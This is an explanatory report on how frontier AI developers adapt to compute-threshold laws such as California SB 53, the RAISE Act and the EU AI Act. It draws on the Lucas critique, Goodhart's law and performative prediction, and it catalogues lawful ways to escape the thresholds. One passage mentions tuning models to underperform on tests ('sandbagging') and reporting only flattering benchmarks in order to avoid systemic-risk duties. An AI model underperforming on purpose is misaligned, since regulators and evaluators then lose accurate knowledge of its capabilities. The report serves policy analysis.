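# Can AI regulators steer developers who adapt to the rules?

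## What does it mean for a regulated firm to adapt back?

Governments have begun to regulate the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Lawmakers worry mainly about severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, but no instrument measures how likely that is. Their rules are therefore based on things an official can count or collect: the computation used in training, the score on a test, the documents a company publishes, and the places where it sells. A company can change all of these without necessarily changing the danger. Regulators of cars, crops and banks had the same problem long before AI.

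California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, targets "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. But the law applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, whether or not the model poses that risk (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the online policy archive AGORA).

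A developer might cut a planned training run from 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to 0.9 × 10²⁶ to stay outside SB 53. This fully complies with the law, but its effect on the danger depends on how the developer adapts. If it just trains for less time, the model is weaker and the danger probably falls. If its engineers make up the shortfall with cleaner data and a better training method, the model is as capable and as dangerous as the one they first planned, but the public no longer gets a report about it. If the developer uses the smaller budget to train a model that is exceptionally good at virology, the danger may well be greater. Governor Gavin Newsom had this last possibility in mind in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes his veto message: "Smaller,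 specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train it. SB 53 uses training compute as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the risk lawmakers want to reduce. Its threshold, the value above which extra duties apply, is 10²⁶ FLOPs. Adaptation is any change a firm makes because of a rule, whether or not it serves the rule's purpose. Gaming is adaptation that improves the proxy without reducing the risk.

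Whether a firm avoids or evades a duty depends on whether it escapes the duty lawfully or by breaking the law, not on what happens to the risk. The developer that settled for a weaker model avoided SB 53 without gaming it, because the danger fell. If it had trained past the compute threshold and hidden how much compute it used, it would have evaded the law. A developer that would have found the better training method even without the law has not adapted, although from outside it looks the same as one that has.

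Regulation is meant to change what firms do. If a developer hires a security team because SB 53 requires it to describe how it protects its model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), it has adapted, and that is a good result. Adaptation is a failure only when the firm complies with the rule but the risk stays the same or grows.

### The rules as of December 2026

Four laws set the main binding duties on frontier developers in Europe and the United States. The EU AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. According to CSIS, the developer of a model trained with at least 10²³ FLOP must prepare technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. At 10²⁵ FLOP or more, the Act treats a model as posing "systemic risk", and its developer must also run evaluations (tests of what the model can do or how it behaves), assess and mitigate risks, report serious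 incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Its signatories accept outside evaluation unless the model resembles one already known to be safe or they cannot find a competent evaluator.

The three American state laws are very similar, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes their thresholds as materially identical. Each law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, so a developer cannot avoid it by stopping just below it and doing the remaining training as fine-tuning. Every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. "Large" frontier developers, those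 with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and limit severe risks. They must send the state summaries of any assessment of risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²³ FLOP (basic duties); 10²⁵ FLOP or official designation (full duties) | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
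| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, by severity (Code of Practice) | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Outside check | Evaluation, with exceptions (Code of Practice) | None required | None required | Yearly compliance audit |
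| Registration | Notice to the Commission for systemic-risk models | None | Every two years | Yearly |
| Start | August 2025 for these duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is weeks away from taking effect. Registration is already open, and on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, is the first in the country to require an outside audit. The bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the findings, but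 it lets the developer restrict what the auditor copies or takes away.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California caps them at $1 million per violation (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026), and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. A million dollars is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer that counts as large. If these laws push firms to rearrange their affairs, it is probably more because of publicity, paperwork and exposure to lawsuits than because of the fines.

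None of the state laws contains a backstop, meaning a second, cruder limit that still binds after firms have gamed the main measure. The laws do not cover models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, however capable they are. In the EU, the AI Office can use its discretion to designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, which partly serves as a backstop.

### Five ways to respond

The most common response may be real compliance. Latham & Watkins advise clients to arrange for auditors, name a senior person responsible for AI safety and document how incidents are reported to the board. Some of this is new behaviour, but the California legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory.

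A firm can also keep its product but change the feature that the rule measures, as Chrysler did when it designed a 2001 car so that American environmental rules classed it as a light truck. When many firms do this, it produces bunching, an excess of firms or products just on the more lightly regulated side of a threshold. Legislators have blocked some workarounds in advance. For example, SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer gains nothing by splitting itself into subsidiaries. Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, is harder to write into a rule. An early version of the RAISE Act named distilled models, but the final text does not, and CSIS points out that naming one technique fails to cover the next one that makes small models powerful.

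Developers can also respond by changing their reporting without changing the model. They can choose which tests to run, how to word the results and what to redact. All three state laws permit redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

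A developer can also respond to a rule by relocating or by withholding a model. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a developer could in principle avoid it by staying out of the state and giving up its customers there. Regulatory arbitrage is moving or restructuring an activity so that a lighter rule applies. Leakage is the part of a rule's effect that is lost when activity shifts to firms or places the rule does not cover. Keeping a model in-house is a milder form of withholding. It postpones the transparency report, which is due on release, but a large developer must still give the state a summary of its assessments of internal use.

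Firms can also press legislators to change the rule itself. The RAISE Act originally included a duty to use third-party evaluators, but the duty met fierce opposition and the signed text omitted it. The California legislature added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. CSIS attributes the fragility of these clauses to industry opposition. It describes firms and governments as coevolving, with modest bills that mirror industry practice becoming law while more demanding ones fail. Lobbying counts as a way of adapting because a firm that gets a duty removed has no need to game it, even though this kind of lobbying is lawful and some of it gives legislators new information about the technology.

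### Between avoidance and evasion

Legal scholars use the term "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) catalogued the forms it could take under the EU AI Act, searching the Act the way a security tester searches software for holes. They included a tactic only if it was lawful, ran against the Act's intent and made economic sense. On the last point, they cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, against maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A firm therefore has reason to look for lawful ways to reduce its duties under the Act, saving compliance costs while avoiding fines.

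The most ambitious moves take a product out of the Act's scope. The Act defines an AI system as machine-based and to some degree autonomous, so a firm might place a person between the software and the decision and say that the person decides. People tend to over-rely on such advice, even when it is wrong, so the risk remains. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers made a comparable move by altering plants with radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which fell outside the definition and gave similar results.

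A firm can also stay in scope and claim an exemption. The Act exempts systems used only for scientific research, and it places fewer obligations on open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. A firm could label product development as research, much as Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption. Or it could call a model open-source while releasing the weights under a restrictive licence and without documentation, a practice known as open-washing.

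In the remaining moves, a firm accepts regulation but tries to qualify for a category with lighter duties. A company selling to schools, a high-risk field under the Act, might present its product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. A developer might try to stay out of the systemic-risk tier by reporting only the benchmarks on which its model looks ordinary, or by tuning the model to underperform on tests ("sandbagging"). It could also distil a model above 10²⁵ FLOP into one below that threshold, or spread training over so many machines that nobody can add up the compute. A company that builds on someone else's high-risk system might steer it with prompts instead of retraining it, then argue that it made no "substantial modification" and so owes none of the original provider's duties.

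These are moves that firms could make. Yew and colleagues say that little avoision under the Act had been documented when they wrote, and that they rely on precedents from other fields. Courts had not yet interpreted the Act, and some of these arguments would surely fail. Google once argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to conduct on its remote servers, but the court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

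The requirement that a move run against the law's intent is also unreliable. The EU Act has two declared aims, to protect people and to promote innovation. A developer that learns to get the same abilities from a tenth of the compute has fallen below the compute threshold the Act uses as a proxy, but has also produced the kind of innovation the Act is meant to promote. Intent alone doesn't settle whether this is evasion or innovation, so one also has to ask what happened to the risk. The legal standing of the same move also varies by jurisdiction. A California developer that sandbagged its model and then published the scores as a fair picture of catastrophic risk would probably be making a misleading statement under SB 53, which is plain evasion.

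### Why the regulator's own evidence changes

Firms' responses to a rule change what the regulator later observes, a circularity that social scientists call reflexivity. Suppose officials observe that the models with the most training compute are the most capable, and set a regulatory threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers then plan with the threshold in mind. Before the rule, a model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP indicated how large a model its developer wanted or could afford. Now it may also indicate that the developer wanted to avoid the rule's requirements. In economics, the general form of this problem is the Lucas critique, the argument that relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another because people change their decisions.

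*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that under risk-based AI rules in general, firms split up or relabel systems to fit a less strictly regulated category and push risk on to their customers, so compliance rises while harm appears elsewhere. Paz regards this as normal behaviour under competition, which seems right, so a regulator should plan for it even without suspecting bad faith. But the paper offers no measurements, and the size of the effect matters because a rule that prevents ten injuries and displaces three still does good.

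This adaptation is hard to measure. According to Epoch AI estimates reported by CSIS, three tracked models were above 10²⁶ FLOP as of May 2026, and about fifteen were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Some developers in the lower group may have stayed below 10²⁶ because of a law. Others may have lacked the money or chips, found a more efficient method, or finished before the law existed. The count is the same in every case. California's Department of Technology has to work with this kind of evidence when it recommends whether to update the definitions in SB 53, which it must do by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Its most recent data will come from a year in which every developer knew the threshold.

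## Why can a relation that held before a rule break after it?

A compute threshold relies on a pattern in past data. The models trained with the most computation have usually been the most capable, and more capable models can do more harm. In the 1970s economists used similar patterns to advise governments, but several of the patterns broke down once governments acted on them. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas explained how this could happen even if the original statistics were sound.

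Forecasters at the time described the economy with an equation of the form

y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ, u(t) )

Here y is the state of the economy (output, prices and so on), x is what the government sets, such as tax rates, and u is random shocks. The parameters θ are numbers such as the share of extra income that households spend. Forecasters estimated θ from past data. To compare two policies, they put each policy's path of x into the equation and kept θ the same.

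Lucas objected that θ summarises decisions that households and firms based on the policy they expected. If they expect a different policy, they will decide differently. He therefore wrote the parameters as θ(λ), where λ describes the rule the government uses to set x. A new rule affects the economy directly through x and indirectly through θ(λ), and the standard method left out the indirect effect.

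A good forecasting record does not answer this objection. A model can predict the next quarter accurately for years because the policy rule stays the same. Forecasters also kept adjusting their equations in response to recent errors, which hid any drift in θ.

The omitted effect can be large. One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates treated any such credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has a reason to buy now. Lucas considered a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one. He roughly calculated that switching it on would raise the stock of equipment that firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the earlier method implied, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce the ratio somewhat.

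### Inflation and output

Unemployment had tended to be low in years of high inflation, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. The main forecasting models implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation. Lucas built a small model in which the historical pattern is real but this policy would not work. His model uses output instead of unemployment, but the two usually move in opposite directions.

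Imagine sellers in many separate markets. Each sees the price of their own goods but not the general price level. If their own price has risen relative to other prices, it pays to produce more. If all prices have risen together, it doesn't, because the extra money buys no more than before. Sellers can't tell which has happened, so they treat part of any unexpected rise as a relative one. When prices rise faster than everyone expected, sellers are all partly fooled in the same direction, and total output goes up:

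output above trend = s × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

The slope s depends on how strongly sellers respond to relative prices (b) and on how much of the variation in prices usually comes from changes in relative prices. If τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level, then s = b × τ² / (σ² + τ²).

Suppose s is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for many years, so sellers expect 2%. Output is then 1% above trend in a year of 4% inflation and 1% below trend in a year of zero inflation. An economist who plots these years finds that each extra point of inflation reliably goes with half a percent more output. The government relies on this relation and aims for 6% inflation every year, expecting output to stay 2% above trend. Output may be that high at first, but once sellers come to expect 6%, the bracket becomes 6 − 6 and output returns to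 trend, while inflation stays at 6%.

The slope can also change. If the new policy makes inflation more erratic, σ² rises, sellers attribute more of each price rise to general inflation, and s falls.

The sellers in this example only learn what the government is doing; they don't cheat or try to influence a statistic. Lucas concluded that economists could still hope to estimate the effects of a rule that people know and understand, since they can work out what people will expect, but not the effects of a series of improvised decisions. This complicates the choice between a published compute threshold and official discretion, because publishing the number makes it easier for developers to plan around it but also makes their response easier to predict.

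### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, reached a similar idea from observation. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had been most closely tied to national income. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, quotes an earlier paper in which the Bank's economists judged their equations for such relations accurate enough to guide policy, and then re-examines those equations with newer data.

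In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, Goodhart recalls that many of these relations had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures countries had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked, as a joke based on limited observation, that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The oil shock of 1973–74 had disturbed all the relations. Selection may explain some of the remaining breakdown, since a measure chosen because it looked most stable in old data will often look less stable in new data.

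Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of Lucas's argument, without the theory. He also thinks it is broader, because it covers the authorities' behaviour. Officials who have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation by the firms they supervise.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997 and is more sweeping than Goodhart's own. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) observe in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that writers have stretched the law until its meaning is perhaps ambiguous, and that Lucas's and Campbell's ideas, like Goodhart's, began as specific claims.

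The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, proposed what is now called Campbell's law. The more officials rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, he argued, the more pressure they create to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed. The figures improved, but the courts delivered worse justice. In Lucas's example the government only loses a useful relation, whereas the police in Campbell's example did active damage to improve their figures.

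### Ten models and one threshold

An invented example shows how this could happen with training compute. Ten developers each train a model, and each model has a true danger score from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as dangerous. The regulator sees only compute and sets a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The next year, the developers build models with the same capabilities and danger scores, but three of them have found ways to use less compute.

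| Model | Danger score | Compute before the rule | Compute after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 30 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 22 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 44 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| F | 58 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| G | 52 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| H | 71 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| I | 69 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| J | 93 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

On the old data, all five dangerous models are above the threshold and all five harmless ones are below it. After the rule, eight models are below the threshold, so the rule misses three of the five dangerous models it was written to cover. Model H is more dangerous than model I, but only the developer of I has any duties.

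The overall relation between compute and danger has barely changed. The correlation between the danger score and the logarithm of compute, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, falls only from 0.96 to 0.92, because compute in the table ranges over a factor of sixty and three models have moved only a short way along it. But those three models crossed the rule's threshold. A regulator could therefore publish an accurate study showing that compute still predicts danger very well, even though the rule's threshold misses most of the dangerous models.

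The table doesn't prove that the developers of F, G and H responded to the rule. Perhaps the developer of H would have adopted the method that uses less compute anyway. Lucas similarly noted in a footnote that technological change also makes parameters drift. But if training had come to require less compute for everyone, I and J would probably have needed less too. Only the models just above the threshold changed, which suggests that the rule was the cause.

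### Setting a rule that expects a response

A regulator that knew how far developers would go to adapt to a rule could allow for it in advance. Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied this kind of problem in 2016 under the name strategic classification. The rule-maker first publishes a classifier, a rule that sorts cases into categories. Everyone subject to it can then spend money or effort to change their features before being sorted, and does so if the better category is worth more than what they spend. The rule-maker tries to choose the classifier that will work best after everyone has responded.

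Suppose each of the ten developers could cut its compute by a factor of up to 2.5 without losing capability, and would do so to escape the rule, but larger cuts would cost it more than complying. Under a threshold of 1, the developer of H can get down to 0.8 and escape, while the developer of I can only reach 1.6. If the regulator sets the threshold at 0.4 instead, the developer of F can get no lower than 0.48, so F, G, H, I and J are all covered and their developers have no reason to cut compute.

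This rule sorts the models correctly again, but it burdens developers it was never aimed at. The harmless models D and E, planned at 0.5 and 0.8, would now be covered unless their developers re-engineered them to use less compute. The regulator would also have to defend a threshold that looks far too strict on past data. And if some developers can cut compute by a factor of ten and others hardly at all, no single threshold will separate the harmful models from the harmless ones.

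### Chasing a moving target

Regulators rarely know how far firms will go to avoid a rule, so they can only reset the threshold to fit the new data. In the example, a threshold of 0.85 would fit the second year's data perfectly. But the developers of F, G and H could get down to 0.48, 0.6 and 0.8, so all three could escape again.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of this chase. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning looks for the rule that makes the smallest errors on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with one, D(r), that depends on the rule r in use. Their framework includes strategic classification as a special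 case, but it makes assumptions about how smoothly the data respond to the rule instead of modelling what each person wants, as *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains.

Repeated retraining means using a rule, collecting the data that result, finding the rule that fits them best, and starting again. A rule is stable if this process returns the same rule. The best rule is the one with the smallest errors on the data that it produces itself. These can be different rules, as a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues demonstrates. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and a coin comes up heads with probability

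½ + (μ + εr)X

The forecaster predicts ½ + rX. Here μ is the real effect of X, and ε is how strongly the forecast pushes the outcome. If both are 0.2, a forecaster who starts with r = 0 sees an effect of 0.2 in the data and sets r to 0.2. That forecast raises the effect to 0.24, so the forecaster next sets r to 0.24, then 0.248, and so on towards 0.25. At r = 0.25 the forecast matches the data, so retraining doesn't change it. But the best value of r is one third, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. It slightly overstates the effect but makes the coin more predictable.

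In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish between learning an existing pattern and steering people towards a more convenient one. They compare stable rules to echo chambers because the data a stable rule produces never contradict it. If a compute threshold were stable in this sense, every annual review would find no reason to change it, even if a different threshold would prevent more harm. Which threshold is best also depends on what the regulator counts as an error. If it counts only misclassified models, it could improve its score by steering developers into categories that are easier to tell apart, without making anyone safer.

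In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued that such a chase can end, because a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds continuously to it. They were answering Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that any authoritative economic forecast would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself. On a graph of outcomes against forecasts, both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

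That argument establishes that a stable point exists, but not that retraining will find it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it will under three conditions:

- Changing the rule by an amount d moves the data by at most ε × d.
- The loss function, which scores errors, is smooth: when the data move by an amount m, its slope changes by at most β × m.
- The loss function is also strongly curved, with curvature of at least γ, so the best-fitting rule moves by at most (β/γ) × m.

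Together these mean that if the rule changes by d in one round, it changes by at most (εβ/γ) × d in the next. If ε is smaller than γ/β, each change is smaller than the last, and the rules settle on a single stable point. If εβ/γ is 0.5, at most about 3% of the original gap to that point remains after five rounds. If people respond too strongly to small changes in the rule, retraining may never settle.

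Compute thresholds fit these conditions poorly. The count of misclassified models is neither smooth nor curved, and a small change in the threshold can move a whole cluster of developers across it. The theory also assumes that the same rule always produces the same data, but training methods improve from year to year regardless of the law. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that annual revision will converge, though it does show that the concern is how sharply developers react to each change.

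### How much does it matter in practice?

Lucas showed that relations can change, but how much they change has to be measured, and in monetary policy the change has often looked small. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) starts from the puzzle that simple models, which predicted output and inflation from past values and ignored expectations, often seemed to work equally well before and after the US Federal Reserve clearly changed its behaviour. According to one estimate, the Fed raised interest rates by 0.81 points for each extra point of inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, and by 1.53 points from 1987 to 1997.

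Rudebusch tested whether this could happen even if Lucas was right. He simulated economies in which people look ahead and know the central bank's rule, so the critique applies by construction. Each simulation ran for 30 years under one rule and 30 years under another, with rules based on estimates of what the Federal Reserve had actually done. He then fitted a simple backward-looking model and checked whether a standard statistical test could detect a break between the two halves. The test had a 5% chance of reporting a break when there was none. He ran 5,000 simulations of each combination of economy and rules. The test typically detected the break in about 6% of them, and in no more than 16% for any combination. The estimated parameters had changed, but by too little to matter much economically. When Rudebusch made the economy about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest detection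 rate rose to 45%.

Other economists found larger effects. Jesper Lindé reported significant shifts in a similar exercise in 2001, though Rudebusch objected that Lindé's model of the economy matched real data badly. Lubik and Surico replied to Rudebusch in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (2009). Rudebusch had made some of the earlier rules respond more strongly to inflation, because the weak response estimated from history made his simulated economies unstable. Lubik and Surico used a model that allows for a weak response, and found that the change of policy altered both the model's parameters and the size of its errors. Once they accounted for the change in the errors, they found that the critique mattered in practice.

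Models built to survive the critique have problems too. After 1976 many economists turned to models based on "deep" parameters, such as people's tastes and the available technology, which were expected to stay the same under a new policy. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer devised tests of this assumption in *Are Deep Parameters Stable* (2003). According to Rudebusch, their tests rejected the stability of one strongly forward-looking model of this type. A model of developers' incentives could likewise fail a test that a crude extrapolation passes.

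These results are a good reason not to assume that every rule defeats itself, but they are less reassuring about AI thresholds. Rudebusch studied moderate policy changes that affected millions of people, few of whom had any reason to track the central bank's exact rule. A compute threshold applies to a handful of companies, all of which have lawyers and know the exact number. A break in the relation would also be harder to detect, because Rudebusch's test had 240 quarters of data and a known date for the change, while very few models are above 10²⁶ FLOP.

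### Cost, stakes and cause

Goodhart returned to his law almost fifty years later with a formal model. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, consider a statistician who fits a formula to honest data and then applies it to people who want a high score and can inflate their reported features at a cost. In the simplest case, the cost of faking a feature rises with the square of the exaggeration, and c measures how steeply it rises. If the formula gives that feature the weight w, each person exaggerates it by w/c, which inflates their score by w²/c.

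Doubling the cost of faking therefore halves the error. Doubling the weight quadruples it, because people exaggerate twice as much and each unit of exaggeration counts double. A statistician who knows the costs can subtract the expected error and make accurate predictions again. But people still spend money on exaggerating, because anyone who stopped would get too low a score.

For a compute threshold, the equivalent of the weight is how much a developer gains by staying below the threshold. The American state laws impose only small fines, so that gain is modest, and a developer is unlikely to weaken its best model to get it. But it might well choose the more efficient of two training methods if the difference in cost were small.

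Whether the relation survives also depends on how the proxy affects the real outcome. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, exaggeration is assumed never to affect the true outcome, so all adaptation in it counts as gaming. Real proxies vary in this respect, and Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, treat causality as central to working out when pursuing a proxy helps the real goal and when it harms it. If a rule limits something that directly causes the danger, a firm can't improve its figures without reducing the danger too. A label such as "research system", by contrast, is very easy to change and has no effect on what a model can do. Training compute is in between, because better data and methods can replace some of it but not all. A compute threshold will therefore keep working only as long as these substitutes are expensive.

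## Do developers stay below compute thresholds?

Legislators chose training compute largely because developers can estimate it early. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the case for using it in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer has to budget for chips before training starts, so it can tell by then which duties it will have. Compute is a single number that outsiders can in principle check against the chips used. It also rises with the cost of a model, so a high threshold spares small companies. Most importantly, training with more compute tends to produce a more capable model, a pattern researchers have described in scaling laws.

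Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold only as a first filter. Developers would test any model above it, and their further obligations would depend on the results. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, defends the same two-stage design. It argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would ruin start-ups, and that other filters, such as the number of users, can't be applied until after release. It also argues that a company is unlikely to train a frontier model in secret, since it would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government about it.

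Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, disagreed in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), and the lab repeated the argument in a policy primer. Hooker wrote that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and she thought regulators were overestimating their ability to predict what a model of a given size could do. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan went further in 2025 and proposed regulating companies instead of individual models. The filter argument addresses part of Hooker's objection, because a filter can still work if it catches some harmless models, but not if it misses many dangerous ones, since nobody is obliged to test the models it lets through.

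### Counting the operations

For a language model, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes in training. For each token, the model uses each parameter in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

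One of Hooker's examples shows how loosely training compute can track ability. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released a year later, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The smaller model did better on standard tests with about a fifth of the compute.

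An outsider who doesn't know N or D can estimate a training run's compute from the hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and in practice a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 25,000 chips perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in 116 days. But the chip is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so guessing the precision wrongly is enough on its own to put the estimate off by a factor of about two.

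Reinforcement learning makes total compute harder to estimate. In this later stage of training, the model attempts many tasks and developers reinforce the attempts that succeed. The rule of thumb covers only the first stage, and outsiders rarely know how many attempts the model made in the later one.

### Four ways to need less compute

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) identified techniques that could keep a capable model below a threshold. They checked four of these against the EU AI Act and Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump has since revoked the order, but the state laws use the same threshold.

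The simplest technique is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected data. A developer with a model trained on 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP could fine-tune it with another 0.3 × 10²⁶ instead of training a new one with 1.2 × 10²⁶. Neither step alone crosses the threshold, and the executive order left it unclear whether the two should be added. Fine-tuning usually takes less than a tenth of the original compute and mostly adjusts how a model uses abilities it already has. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that it noticeably improves general performance, by about 2%, when it uses 14.4% of the original compute. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15%, which would have created a second threshold to stay below. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting all fine-tuning compute.

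The EU also sets a compute threshold for companies that modify another company's model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model. The rule spares the many companies that make small adjustments, but it might not cover large changes made in several steps. If three companies in turn each added 30% to the compute of the model they received, and officials judged each addition separately, the final model would have used 2.2 times the original compute and none of the three would count as its provider.

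A developer can also train a new model (the student) using what an earlier one (the teacher) has learned. Distillation does this, and kickstarting and reincarnation apply similar ideas to reinforcement learning. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that such reuse can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A student trained with 0.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP might then match a model that would have needed 5 × 10²⁶ from scratch. SB 53 counts the compute applied to the model itself, so the total appears to exclude a separate teacher's training. The EU Act's recitals include compute used to generate synthetic data, which should cover generating the teacher's answers but probably not training the teacher.

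In model expansion, the developer trains a small model, adds parameters to it, and continues training. This is estimated to use 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. A model that would otherwise take 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take between 0.48 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁶, which might or might not be below the threshold.

The last technique moves computation from training to use. A model can use more compute on each question, such as by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by producing many answers and choosing the best. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer usually makes up for about 100 times less compute in training. This would be very expensive for a company with millions of users, because it pays for the extra compute every time someone asks a question, but it could be worthwhile for a person who wants a single dangerous answer. Neither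 SB 53 nor the EU Act counts the compute used to answer questions.

Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to correct for these savings, for example by treating a reused model as if it had used up to ten times its actual compute. This would catch more models, but compute thresholds would lose much of their appeal because developers could no longer determine their duties from a number they already know. The savings also vary with the technique and the task, and the estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

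The study identified ways developers could escape a rule but did not find any developer using them for that purpose. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar quoted in the study, predicted in 2024 that the EU threshold would encourage companies to get their models under it without making them safer. Whether companies do this depends partly on what they would gain.

### When it pays to shrink a training run

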